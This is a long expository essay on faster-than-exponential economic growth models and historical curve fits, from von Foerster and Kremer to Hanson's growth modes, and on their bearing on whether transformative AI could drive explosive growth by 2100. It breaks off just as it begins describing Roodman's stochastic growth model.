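# Faster-than-exponential economic growth and the chance of transformative AI by 2100

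## What faster-than-exponential growth is

Faster-than-exponential growth, or super-exponential growth, is growth whose percentage rate rises over time. It interests economists and forecasters because two long records of economic growth suggest very different futures, and the choice of record affects judgments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up the world economy many times over before 2100.

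One record is income per person at the "frontier", the richest and most technologically advanced economies. The United States usually represents the frontier, and the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that its growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that pace, income doubles every 35 years. If the trend continues to 2100, Americans will be a little over four times as rich as they are now.

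The other record is gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. David Roodman compiled a GWP series for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). By 2019 GWP had reached about $74 trillion. Growth in this series first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to Tom Davidson (2021) in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The growth rate took some 6,400 years to rise tenfold, then only about 500 years to do it again. The ancient figures are rough, but taken at face value they suggest that another tenfold rise, to 30% a year, might be only decades away.

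The frontier record and the GWP record can both be right about the past, since the first covers income per person in a single country over 150 years and the second covers the whole world's output over 12,000 years. They conflict when people use them to forecast. Davidson gives the frontier record more weight for the near future, because its data are recent and better, and gives the GWP record increasing weight for more distant forecasts.

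### The growth equation

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, whatever its size. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles every 23 years. If y is output and t is time, the rule is dy/dt = s·y, where s is the fixed growth rate.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot generalised this rule in 1960, in a paper on world population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes their version as

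dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, which depends on the size of the economy. The exponent B is the scale effect. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. That multiplier raises the growth rate by 41% when B is 0.5 and doubles it when B is 1.

Solving the equation, with y₀ for output today, gives

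y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the expression in brackets starts out positive and shrinks by the same amount every year. Output is that expression raised to a negative power, so output becomes infinite when the expression hits zero. This happens at the date

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

which is the model's finite-time singularity. A simpler form is easier to remember. Today's growth rate is s·y₀^B, so the wait until the singularity is 1 divided by (B × today's growth rate).

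If B = 0.5 and growth is 3% today, the wait is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The path is as follows.

| Years from now | Output (today = 1) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 33 | 4 | 6% |
| 50 | 16 | 12% |
| 60 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% |
| 66.7 | infinite | infinite |

(These are instantaneous rates, so the rise over a full year is somewhat larger.) Constant growth at 3% would have multiplied output only sixfold by year 60. The two paths do not differ greatly for the first three decades and might be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

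A curve can reach infinity by a fixed date if its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Here, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, the next 9.8, and each one after that about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years.

The outcome is very sensitive to B. With B = 1, the singularity is 33 years away, and growth reaches 30% when output has risen tenfold. With B = 0.25, it is 133 years away, and output must rise 10,000-fold before growth reaches 30%. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from GWP since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55.

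On an exact hyperbola, every tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. The historical intervals of 6,400 and 500 years come fairly close to that. The next tenfold rise should have taken about 50 years, bringing growth to 30% by the middle of the twentieth century. That did not happen, and growth has been much steadier since 1900 than a hyperbola implies.

### Acceleration without a singularity

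Hyperbolic growth is only one kind of super-exponential growth. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through a different rule:

dA/dt = A·log A

Ord has in mind AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any quantity A that feeds its own growth. The growth rate here is log A. It rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But log A itself grows at a merely exponential pace, which makes A the exponential of an exponential:

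A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

This double exponential is finite at every date. If growth starts at 3% a year and the growth rate itself compounds at 3% a year, growth reaches 30% a year after 77 years and 300% after 154.

Ord gives a general test for whether a growth curve has a singularity. If dA/dt = f(A), then a small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The curve has a singularity if the sum of these times, over every level from today's to infinity, is finite. The sum is finite for f(A) = A^(1+B) with any B above 0, but infinite for A·log A. Anyone who models growth with the power-law equation therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that any acceleration must end in a singularity. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by the economists Trammell and Korinek, calls it a "Type I" growth explosion when the growth rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes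 infinite at a finite date.

Delays make singularities even harder to reach. If each trip around a feedback loop takes some minimum time, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total stays finite. Ord shows that the rule f(A) = A² produces a hyperbola in continuous time but only a double exponential when growth comes in steps of fixed length. Roodman raises the same problem for economies. In a calculus-based model, innovation is an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt.

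When a growth model has a singularity, the usual claim, as Ord explains it, is that a hyperbola fits some stretch of the path better than an equally simple curve such as an exponential, and that something missing from the equation dominates before t_c. Hardly anyone means the singularity as a forecast of infinite output. The growth economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Exponential models have the same limitation. An animal population may grow exponentially for a while and then level off when it runs short of food, but biologists still use the exponential.

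In a 1960 paper on population, von Foerster and colleagues fitted their equation to 2,000 years of data and, evidently as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, so the equation stopped working decades before that date. A model like this must fail by its singularity date and can fail much sooner, but it can also hold long enough for growth to become very fast. In the worked example, growth passes 30% nearly seven years before the singularity, when output is still finite at 100 times today's level, so the impossibility of infinite output does not rule out 30% growth.

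### Inputs, ideas and returns

The growth equation links output to its own growth without giving a mechanism. Economists supply one with a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. A standard version, which appears in Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, is

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output. K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. A is technology, meaning knowledge such as how to make a smartphone, rather than the phone itself. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much capital contributes.

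If a is one third, doubling the machines while holding everything else fixed raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. This is called diminishing returns to capital. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, since one could in principle copy every factory along with its staff. Economists call this constant returns to scale.

The copied factories need their own machines, but they can share the originals' knowledge, such as a solar panel design, because one factory's use of a design doesn't leave less of it for another. Economists call this property the non-rivalry of ideas, and Paul Romer built it into growth theory in 1990. Because of it, output quadruples if technology doubles along with machines and workers. This is an example of increasing returns, where doubling all the inputs more than doubles output.

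Roodman illustrates the consequence with simple arithmetic. An economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double every input, including technology, and output rises to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input gains four units, going from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, each input gains 36 units, which multiplies output by 49. If technology had stayed fixed, inputs and output would have doubled every generation, and growth would have been exponential.

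The arithmetic works only if more output leads to more of each input. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Capital qualifies because people invest part of what they produce. Labour qualifies where more food means more surviving children, and technology qualifies where a larger economy supports more inventors. A simple case connects this to the scale effect. Suppose capital is the only input, with Y = K^a, and people invest a fixed share s of output, ignoring wear and tear. Then dK/dt = s·K^a, which is the growth equation with B = a − 1. If a is above 1, growth accelerates to a singularity. If a is 1, growth is exponential, and if a is below 1, the growth rate declines. With several accumulable inputs, the sum of their exponents must, roughly speaking, exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, though in practice the sum can fall short if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

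Whether a growth model accelerates depends heavily on which inputs respond to output. In Solow's classic model, only capital does. Labour and technology are exogenous, meaning that the economist sets their growth rates outside the model, often using a constant percentage for technology and a United Nations projection for population. Diminishing returns stop capital from sustaining growth alone, so income per person eventually grows at whatever rate the economist chose for technology. Endogenous models try to explain the growth of technology, and sometimes of population, within the model. When Roodman made every input endogenous, steady growth almost disappeared, and the simulated economies tended either to explode or to decay. Roodman concludes that models in this family produce steady growth only when someone assumes it. I think that is a fair criticism of exogenous models as explanations,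 but it doesn't show that the endogenous ones are true.

### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the world economy would double about every two and a half years, compared with more than two decades now. The definition concerns how fast the economy grows, not whether the growth rate is rising. Constant growth of 35% a year would therefore be explosive but exponential, while the long rise in the growth rate from 0.03% to 0.3% was super-exponential even though growth was very slow.

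Transformative AI (TAI) has several definitions. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term at Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defining it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later quantified it as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year, which is the definition that matters most for growth forecasts. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives their definition as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not account for, to at least three to five times its historical average.

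All of these terms define AI by its effects, but others define it by its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" for a 2025 conference. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky's more detailed definition of TAI also rests partly on abilities. An AI can meet it by performing, unaided and at similar cost to human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

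AI could meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. AI that was superb at generating and testing scientific hypotheses but mediocre at everything else might transform the economy without being AGI. AI could also match people at every intellectual task while output grew far more slowly than 20% a year, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption still took time. Getting from a forecast of when AI will reach human-level ability to a forecast of explosive growth therefore requires a model of how the economy would use it.

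## Why growth could speed up: models of people and ideas

For most of history, a more productive economy could feed more people, and more people meant more potential inventors. Economists have built several growth models around this loop. These models show how growth could accelerate for thousands of years, and some also show why the acceleration might end.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, sets out the simplest version. Output depends on technology A, population P and an amount of land that never changes. With land set to 1,

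Y = A·P^(1−c)

The exponent c is land's share of output, for which one third is already a generous estimate. Income per person is therefore

y = A/P^c

so adding people without improving technology makes everyone poorer.

To this Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population rises when people live above subsistence and falls when they live below it. If population adjusts at once, income never leaves the subsistence level ȳ, and population is as large as technology allows:

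P = (A/ȳ)^(1/c)

If c is one third, population is proportional to the cube of technology. A 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people, each as poor as before.

The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and everybody can use the result because ideas are non-rival. Technology then grows at a rate of g·P, where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/c times as fast as technology,

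(dP/dt)/P = (g/c)·P

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B = 1, and world output follows the same path because income per person is constant. If technology had improved at a fixed rate regardless of population size, population would have grown only exponentially.

The argument applies to people who share ideas, which in the long run means most of the world, so it doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere.

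One objection is that crowded, poor countries have often done little research. If poverty makes people less inventive, extra people might reduce the flow of ideas by making everyone poorer. But with c at one third, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. The objection also matters less over long periods, because population in this model grows in response to better technology, which keeps income and inventiveness per person the same.

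The assumption that technology grows in exact proportion to population is harder to defend. A more general research equation is

dA/dt = g·P^λ·A^φ

If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the last. Combining this equation with the Malthusian one gives a scale effect of

B = λ − c·(1−φ)

If λ is 1 and φ is 0, a given number of people add the same absolute amount to technology each year, however much there is already, and B is still two thirds. With λ still at 1, φ would have to fall to −2 before the acceleration disappeared. Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas become much harder to find, because population responds so strongly to technology.

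The same formula also gives a B of 1 if λ is 0 and φ is 4, in which case people play no part in invention and technology speeds up by itself. Kremer rejects this possibility using modern data. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, which with φ at 4 would have multiplied its growth rate by eight, but no such increase occurred. This argument isn't conclusive, because the relationship might have changed recently, but a theory in which research requires people is simpler.

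### The same loop without a singularity

Kremer adapted his model from one that Ronald Lee published in 1988. Lee's model also has a fixed stock of natural resources, a population that grows faster when income is higher, and technology that improves faster when there are more people. Lee's model differs in that its growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, as Roodman explains.

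As a simplified example, suppose a doubling of population raises its growth rate from 1% to 2%. In Kremer's model, the next three doublings raise the rate to 4%, 8% and 16%. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of population, each doubling adds the same amount, so the rate goes to 3%, 4% and 5%. The rate still rises without limit, but population grows as a double exponential, so there is no singularity.

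Kremer also disagrees with Lee about why people innovate. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when crowding forces them to. If so, rising incomes should have reduced the effort to innovate, but incomes and the pace of technological change have risen together. This favors Kremer's account of invention, but it doesn't show whether growth should depend on population or on its logarithm. Both economists chose functions that kept the algebra manageable, so the singularity comes more from mathematical convenience than from what is known about people and ideas.

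### When output feeds every input

Kremer's basic model leaves out capital and education. Roodman adds them, in a model where output Y feeds technology A, capital K, population P and human capital H, meaning people's education and skills:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3

The missing 0.1 belongs to natural resources, which stay fixed. Each input X changes according to the same rule:

dX/dt = s·A^f·Y − δ·X

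Here s is the rate at which people turn output into the input, δ is the share lost each year to wear, death or forgetting, and f measures how better technology affects what investment yields. Roodman chose these values for illustration:

| Input | s | f | Annual loss (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Capital | 0.25 | 0 | 3% |
| Population | 0.20 | −0.1 | 2% |
| Human capital | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2% |

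The −0.5 for technology means that each advance makes the next one harder. The −0.1 and 0.1 mean that as technology improves, parents have fewer children and educate them more.

Steady growth is impossible in this economy. If output grew at a constant rate, capital, population and human capital would, taken together, grow as fast as output. Their exponents add up to 0.9, so they would account for nine tenths of output growth, and technology would have to grow one tenth as fast as output to account for the rest. But technology can grow steadily only if Y rises as fast as A^1.5, which means technology must grow two thirds as fast as output. Both conditions can hold only if growth is zero.

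Growth is zero when investment exactly replaces what the economy loses each year. This balance is unstable. With slightly more of every input, investment exceeds the losses, and increasing returns widen the gap until output explodes. With slightly less, the losses exceed investment and the economy shrinks.

Roodman ran two simulations to show how fine the line is between explosive growth and a poverty trap. Population starts at 1 in both. The other three inputs start at 0.03117 in one simulation and 0.03107 in the other, a difference of about a third of one percent. The economy that starts higher barely changes for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, while the other falls into a permanent poverty trap. Roodman picked the higher value so that the explosion would come at about the time of the industrial revolution, so the date isn't evidence for the model. The long quiet period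 also depends on starting very close to the dividing line. In Kremer's model, ancient growth is slow simply because there were few people.

If ideas were hard enough to find, the economy would no longer tend to explode. This happens when technology's f is below −9, the value at which the two requirements on technology agree. Roodman calculates an f of about −3 from US data, which show research productivity falling. At that value the economy would still accelerate, though more gently.

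Roodman also shows that when one input goes to infinity, the others either do so at the same moment or dwindle. As that moment approaches, the one-variable growth equation describes each exploding input more and more accurately. This justifies modeling the whole world economy with one equation and one scale effect.

The treatment of population is the model's least realistic feature. In the model, better technology slightly reduces the number of children that a given amount of output supports, but population growth still accelerates without limit as output per person rises. Real populations have a maximum growth rate, and people stopped having more children as they became richer.

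### How falling fertility ends the acceleration

Population growth has such a ceiling in Kremer's fuller model, where it depends on income. It is zero at subsistence, rises to a peak as income rises, and then falls. To hold income at subsistence, population must grow 1/c times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if c is one third. Population can keep up while technology improves slowly, but technology improves faster as population grows, and eventually population falls behind. If population can grow by at most 2.1% a year, the peak rate that the world reached in 1968, income per person must start to rise once technology improves by more than 0.7% a year. Once income passes the level at which population growth peaks, population growth slows.

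In Western Europe the change took several centuries. Total output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820 (Galor and Weil 1997, *Population, Technology, and Growth*). Population growth absorbed two thirds of the gain in both periods. From 1820 to 1870 population grew 40% as fast as output, and from 1929 to 1990 only 20% as fast. Births in England fell from 154 a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. This reversal, after which higher income went with fewer children, is the demographic transition. It has spread across the world since the end of the nineteenth century (Galor 2012, *Fertility and Growth*).

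Economists disagree about why it happened. Galor and Weil attribute it to the pace of technological change. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn all they need by watching their parents, so schooling has little economic value. Frequent changes in methods make parents' knowledge out of date, and education helps people judge and use the new methods. In their model, parents invest nothing in education until technological progress passes a certain speed. Population growth slowly raises progress to that speed. Educated workers then make progress faster, which makes education more valuable still.

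At first this progress also makes families richer, so they have more children and educate them better, and population growth rises. Later the shift towards education dominates and population growth falls. This is consistent with the rise in English schooling, from an average of 2.3 years for people born in the first years of the nineteenth century to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. The pace of progress in the model still rises with the size of the population, so that pace levels off only if population does, or if extra people stop making much difference.

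Jones gets a similar result in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) from how people divide their time between work and children. When wages are very low, a rise lets people afford the bare necessities with less work, which leaves more time for children. When wages are high, each hour spent on children means giving up more income, and people choose to have fewer. Death rates fall as consumption rises. Population growth therefore rises and then declines as the economy becomes more productive.

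In this model, whether an industrial revolution happens depends on whether new ideas can overcome the limits of the land. In the notation used for Kremer's model, they can if λ/(1−φ) is greater than c, which is equivalent to B being above 0. Otherwise, technology and population can grow forever while people remain at subsistence. With Jones's values (λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and c = one third), B is 0.58, which happens to be close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from GWP by a completely different method.

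Jones started a simulation in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people. It produced thousands of years of near-stagnation and then, with no outside push, a sharp rise in growth around the time of the industrial revolution. The simulated population was too large throughout. To match the population record exactly, Jones added changes in property rights, represented by the share of output that goes to inventors. With this change, the economy produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as at the start. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help that old ideas give to new ones for a factor of 4, and better property rights for a factor of 245.

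The last figure needs caution because Jones had no direct measurements of property rights over 25,000 years and inferred the values needed to match the population data. Those values could reflect anything else that made people more inventive, such as science or printing. Even so, the result weakens the idea that population alone determined when growth took off, since removing the twentieth-century improvement in property rights from the model delayed the take-off by more than 300 years.

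After the take-off, growth in this simulation peaks and declines. Population growth is highest in 2025, more than half a century later than in reality, and consumption per person grows fastest around 2125, at a little over 2.5% a year. In the very long run, income growth is a fixed multiple of population growth. Jones assumed that births and deaths both eventually approach zero, so income growth also fades, but only after people have become immensely rich.

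Davidson describes an old loop in which ideas raised output, higher output increased the population, and more people produced more ideas. Falling fertility matters so much for acceleration because it removes population growth from this loop. After about 1880, extra output in rich countries still funded machines and research, but it no longer produced more people.

Whether the remaining inputs could keep growth accelerating without population depends on whether their exponents still sum to more than 1. Roodman refines that rule by adjusting the exponents for the effect of technology on investment. Technology itself then counts for 1/(1−f), and each of the others for about 0.3. A total below 1 makes steady growth possible. His parameters give these totals:

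| Inputs that output feeds | Total if technology's f is −0.5 | Total if technology's f is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, capital, human capital and population | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| Technology, capital and human capital | 1.29 | 0.86 |

Losing population's contribution is enough to end the acceleration when f is −3, as the US data suggest, but when f is −0.5 the other inputs could sustain it on their own. The dividing line is about −1.6. So the demographic transition can explain why growth stopped accelerating, but only if finding ideas is also getting harder fairly quickly. Counting education as an input that can grow without limit also makes acceleration look easier than it probably is. AI matters to these models because it could let output once again produce something that does the work of people, and the demographic explanation doesn't cover what would happen then.

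### The knife-edge problem

Growth in the richest countries has been close to exponential since the transition, and exponential growth is surprisingly hard to explain. Suppose a constant number of researchers improve technology, A, according to dA/dt = g·A^φ. Growth is then exponential only if φ is exactly 1. The same is true of the exponent on capital in an economy with no other input. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and critics doubt that such a precise condition holds in reality.

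The impossibility of steady growth in Roodman's economy is a special case of a theorem that Jakub Growiec published in 2007. Growiec (2010) explains that the need for an exact value comes from the assumption of exponential growth itself, whatever model the economist uses to produce it.

How much this matters depends on how far φ is from 1. Suppose an economy is growing at 2% a year. If φ is 1.1, growth reaches 2.9% after 150 years and the singularity arrives after 500. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to 1.5% after 150 years. Changes of this size should be visible in a record as long as that of the United States. But if φ is 1.02, growth rises only to 2.13% in 150 years, which is too small a change to detect. An economy with φ slightly above or below 1 would look exponential for centuries, so φ need not be exactly 1 to explain the near-constancy of modern growth, though we still need to explain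 why φ, or whatever takes its place, should be so close to 1.

Semi-endogenous growth models offer one. They set φ below 1, so that ideas get harder to find, and let the number of researchers grow with the population. Technology's growth rate is then g·P^λ/A^(1−φ). This stays constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

growth rate of technology = λ·n/(1−φ)

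where n is population growth. Kremer gives an example in which φ is 0.4 and λ is 1.2, so that population growth of 1% a year sustains technological growth of 2%. No exact value of φ is necessary, and the economy moves towards this rate by itself. If technology grows faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the number of researchers rises, and growth slows.

The exact condition now applies to population, which must grow in proportion to its own size. This seems natural, since two parents can raise as many children in a large country as in a small one, but it gives steady growth only if the number of children per parent stays the same. In the United States, Roodman notes, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. Semi-endogenous models can fit this pattern if a rising share of people became researchers,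 but that share cannot rise forever. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) observe that permanent growth in these models depends entirely on population, because it is hard to think of any other input that people don't produce and that can keep growing.

Another reply is that when a market grows, more firms enter and the range of products widens. Each firm's research improves its own products, so a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products without necessarily improving any of them faster. In a model by Smulders and Peretto (1998), the scale effect fades as the economy becomes very large, because the knowledge that each firm can use stops depending on the economy's size. In *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto 2018), production rises more than proportionally with the factor that drives growth. This would normally lead to an explosion, but the economy settles at steady exponential growth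 for a wide range of parameter values and from any starting point.

This answers the claim that steady growth always needs an exact parameter, but only if new products keep appearing at the right pace. If the range of products stopped growing, nothing would dilute the more-than-proportional feedback, and growth should accelerate. The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* credits Davidson with drawing attention to this case. It also suggests that people who study AI and growth have relied too much on semi-endogenous models, partly because Charles Jones, the models' best-known proponent, is also interested in AI.

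Some recent evidence supports the strong feedback. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, reduce a model of this type to one equation for the growth rate of income per person and fit it to a panel of countries since the industrial revolution. They find increasing returns to the knowledge that firms accumulate. Because the estimate assumes the model's structure, it is better evidence about the strength of the feedback than about whether firm entry restrains it.

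### A single change instead of a loop

Population size has a causal role in all the accelerating models so far. In 2002, Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published a model that explains the industrial revolution without giving population size that role. Their model economy has two methods of production. Farming needs land, labour and capital, while industry needs only labour and capital. The productivity of each method improves at a constant rate, which Hansen and Prescott assume rather than derive.

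At first, industry is too unproductive to be worth using, so everyone farms, and population growth absorbs any productivity gains, as Malthus described. Eventually industry becomes productive enough for factories to compete for workers and capital, and production shifts to them. The fixed supply of land then stops holding income down. Growth in income per person rises during this shift, then settles at a steady rate.

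An industrial revolution is bound to happen in Hansen and Prescott's model because the conditions for it are there from the start. Jones points this out and finds the same feature in Galor and Weil's model. By contrast, a 1998 model by Robert Lucas needs an outside shock that makes education more rewarding. In Galor and Weil's model, the take-off comes when the population is large enough. Hansen and Prescott's would come on the same date with half as many people, because population doesn't affect how fast either method improves.

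Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If growth accelerated because the economy got bigger, further expansion might accelerate it again once something replaced the missing link to population. If it accelerated because industry was less limited by land, that gain has already happened. Another acceleration would need a new method of production that overcomes some other limit, and the size of the economy would be little help in predicting when that would happen.

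The two explanations also imply different histories of population growth. Kremer's model predicts that it sped up for thousands of years before the first factories, while Hansen and Prescott's predicts that it stayed roughly constant until production began to shift away from the land.

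## Curves fitted to the history of world output

If growth speeds up because the economy gets bigger, the growth rate should have risen along with output for thousands of years. Since 1960, researchers have fitted curves to the historical record to test this, and have extended the curves forward to estimate when growth might become explosive. The curves fit the distant past fairly well but give very different dates for explosive growth, mainly because they differ in how much weight they give to the decades since about 1960, when growth stopped accelerating.

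### Fits to world population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began their 1960 paper with the observation that exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two separate groups each grow at 2% a year, so does their combined population. But if people compete for land or copy each other's inventions, growth should depend on how many of them there are. The authors therefore let the growth rate vary with population and fitted the resulting hyperbola to 2,000 years of estimates. It has the form

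y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

so the logarithm of population forms a straight line against the logarithm of the years left until the singularity, t_c. Roodman suspects that they settled on t_c somewhat informally and then fitted the line by least squares, the standard way of drawing a line as close as possible to a set of points. If so, the famous date of Friday, 13 November 2026 was more an assumption of the fit than a result.

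A simple hyperbola shows roughly where the forecast went wrong. Suppose B is 1, and the curve starts from the actual population of 1960 and reaches infinity on the predicted date. Population then doubles each time the number of years left before that date halves.

| Year | Years left | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 33 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
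| 2010 | 17 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 2018 | 8 | 24 | 7.5 |

Actual population stayed fairly close to this curve for three decades. It then fell far behind, because population growth had been slowing since 1968.

Kremer tested the theory of people and ideas on a much longer series, from one million BCE to 1960. The regression needed no guess about the date of the singularity. For each pair of neighbouring dates, Kremer calculated the average growth rate of population and compared it with population at the start of the interval:

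growth rate = s·P^B + constant + error

The estimate of B was 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate) of 0.112. Exponential growth would require a B of 0, which is eleven standard errors away. Kremer's basic theory implies a B of 1, slightly below the estimate. The series stops just before fertility began to fall worldwide. That is reasonable for testing a theory of the Malthusian era, but the result doesn't show whether the relationship still held after fertility fell.

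Roodman also objects that the regression attaches a single random error to each interval, whether the interval lasts five years or five thousand. A plague reduces population, which reduces later growth, so the effects of early shocks build up over a long interval. Roodman generated artificial histories with a known B and tried to recover it from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with a method that lets shocks accumulate. When Roodman applied the second method to population from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the estimate of B was 0.56, about half of Kremer's. Some of that difference may come from the extra decades of data.

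### Hanson's growth modes

The population fits assume that growth accelerates smoothly. An alternative is that history consists of a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted this pattern to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. He called the periods growth modes.

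A new growth mode starts as a small part of the world economy. The output of early farming communities might double every 860 years while that of the hunters around them doubled every 230,000, but farming would make little difference to the total until it overtook hunting. After that, the whole economy would grow at farming's pace.

The simplest version, which Hanson revised in 2000, models world output as a sum of four exponentials. Its average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's three, so it should fit better even if history was hyperbolic.

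One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three exponentials that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

A larger exponent a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. If a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. Hanson estimated an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and helped improve it.

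| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Became dominant | Doubling time, preferred version | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming it would differ from industry by as much as earlier modes differed from each other. In the preferred version, farming doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compared hunting with a trend from before human history, the growth of the largest animal brains. These doubled in size every 34 million years, so hunting was about 150 times as fast. Speeding up industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the same ratios gives an economy that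 doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The date is much less certain. If world output had to double as many times under industry as it did under hunting or farming, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the industrial part's doublings after it becomes dominant gives 2067 and 2075. With four exponentials, the three most recent modes give 1963, 2032 and 2066, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson concluded that a transition was likely within the next century, though the abstract of a later version says that the pattern "weakly suggests" this. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a restatement on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes the economy switching within about five years to a mode in which it doubles at least once a month.

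Hanson checked the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The four exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late, though it got almost the same doubling time for industry. Hanson took this to mean that the estimated growth rates were more reliable than the transition dates.

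Growth since 2000 also counts against the estimated speeds. If industry and the older economy contribute equally in 2020, as in the preferred version, growth in that year should be halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5%, and should then keep rising towards 12% without any new mode. GWP grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, which is a doubling time of 19 years, and growth was slowing by the end. If 19 years is industry's true doubling time, industry grows only about 48 times as fast as farming, and another jump of that size would make the economy double in five months rather than two weeks. That would still be far above 30% a year. The forecast of very fast growth therefore holds even with a large error in the estimated speeds, but it depends on another jump happening, and two or three past transitions are little evidence about whether one will.

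Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. In that case, size matters for growth even though growth doesn't accelerate smoothly.

### Roodman's model of random growth

Fitting a curve to past output and calling the differences "error" is a weak test. As a contributor to the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out, any curve will fit if nobody specifies how the errors behave. Roodman therefore built randomness into the growth equation itself:

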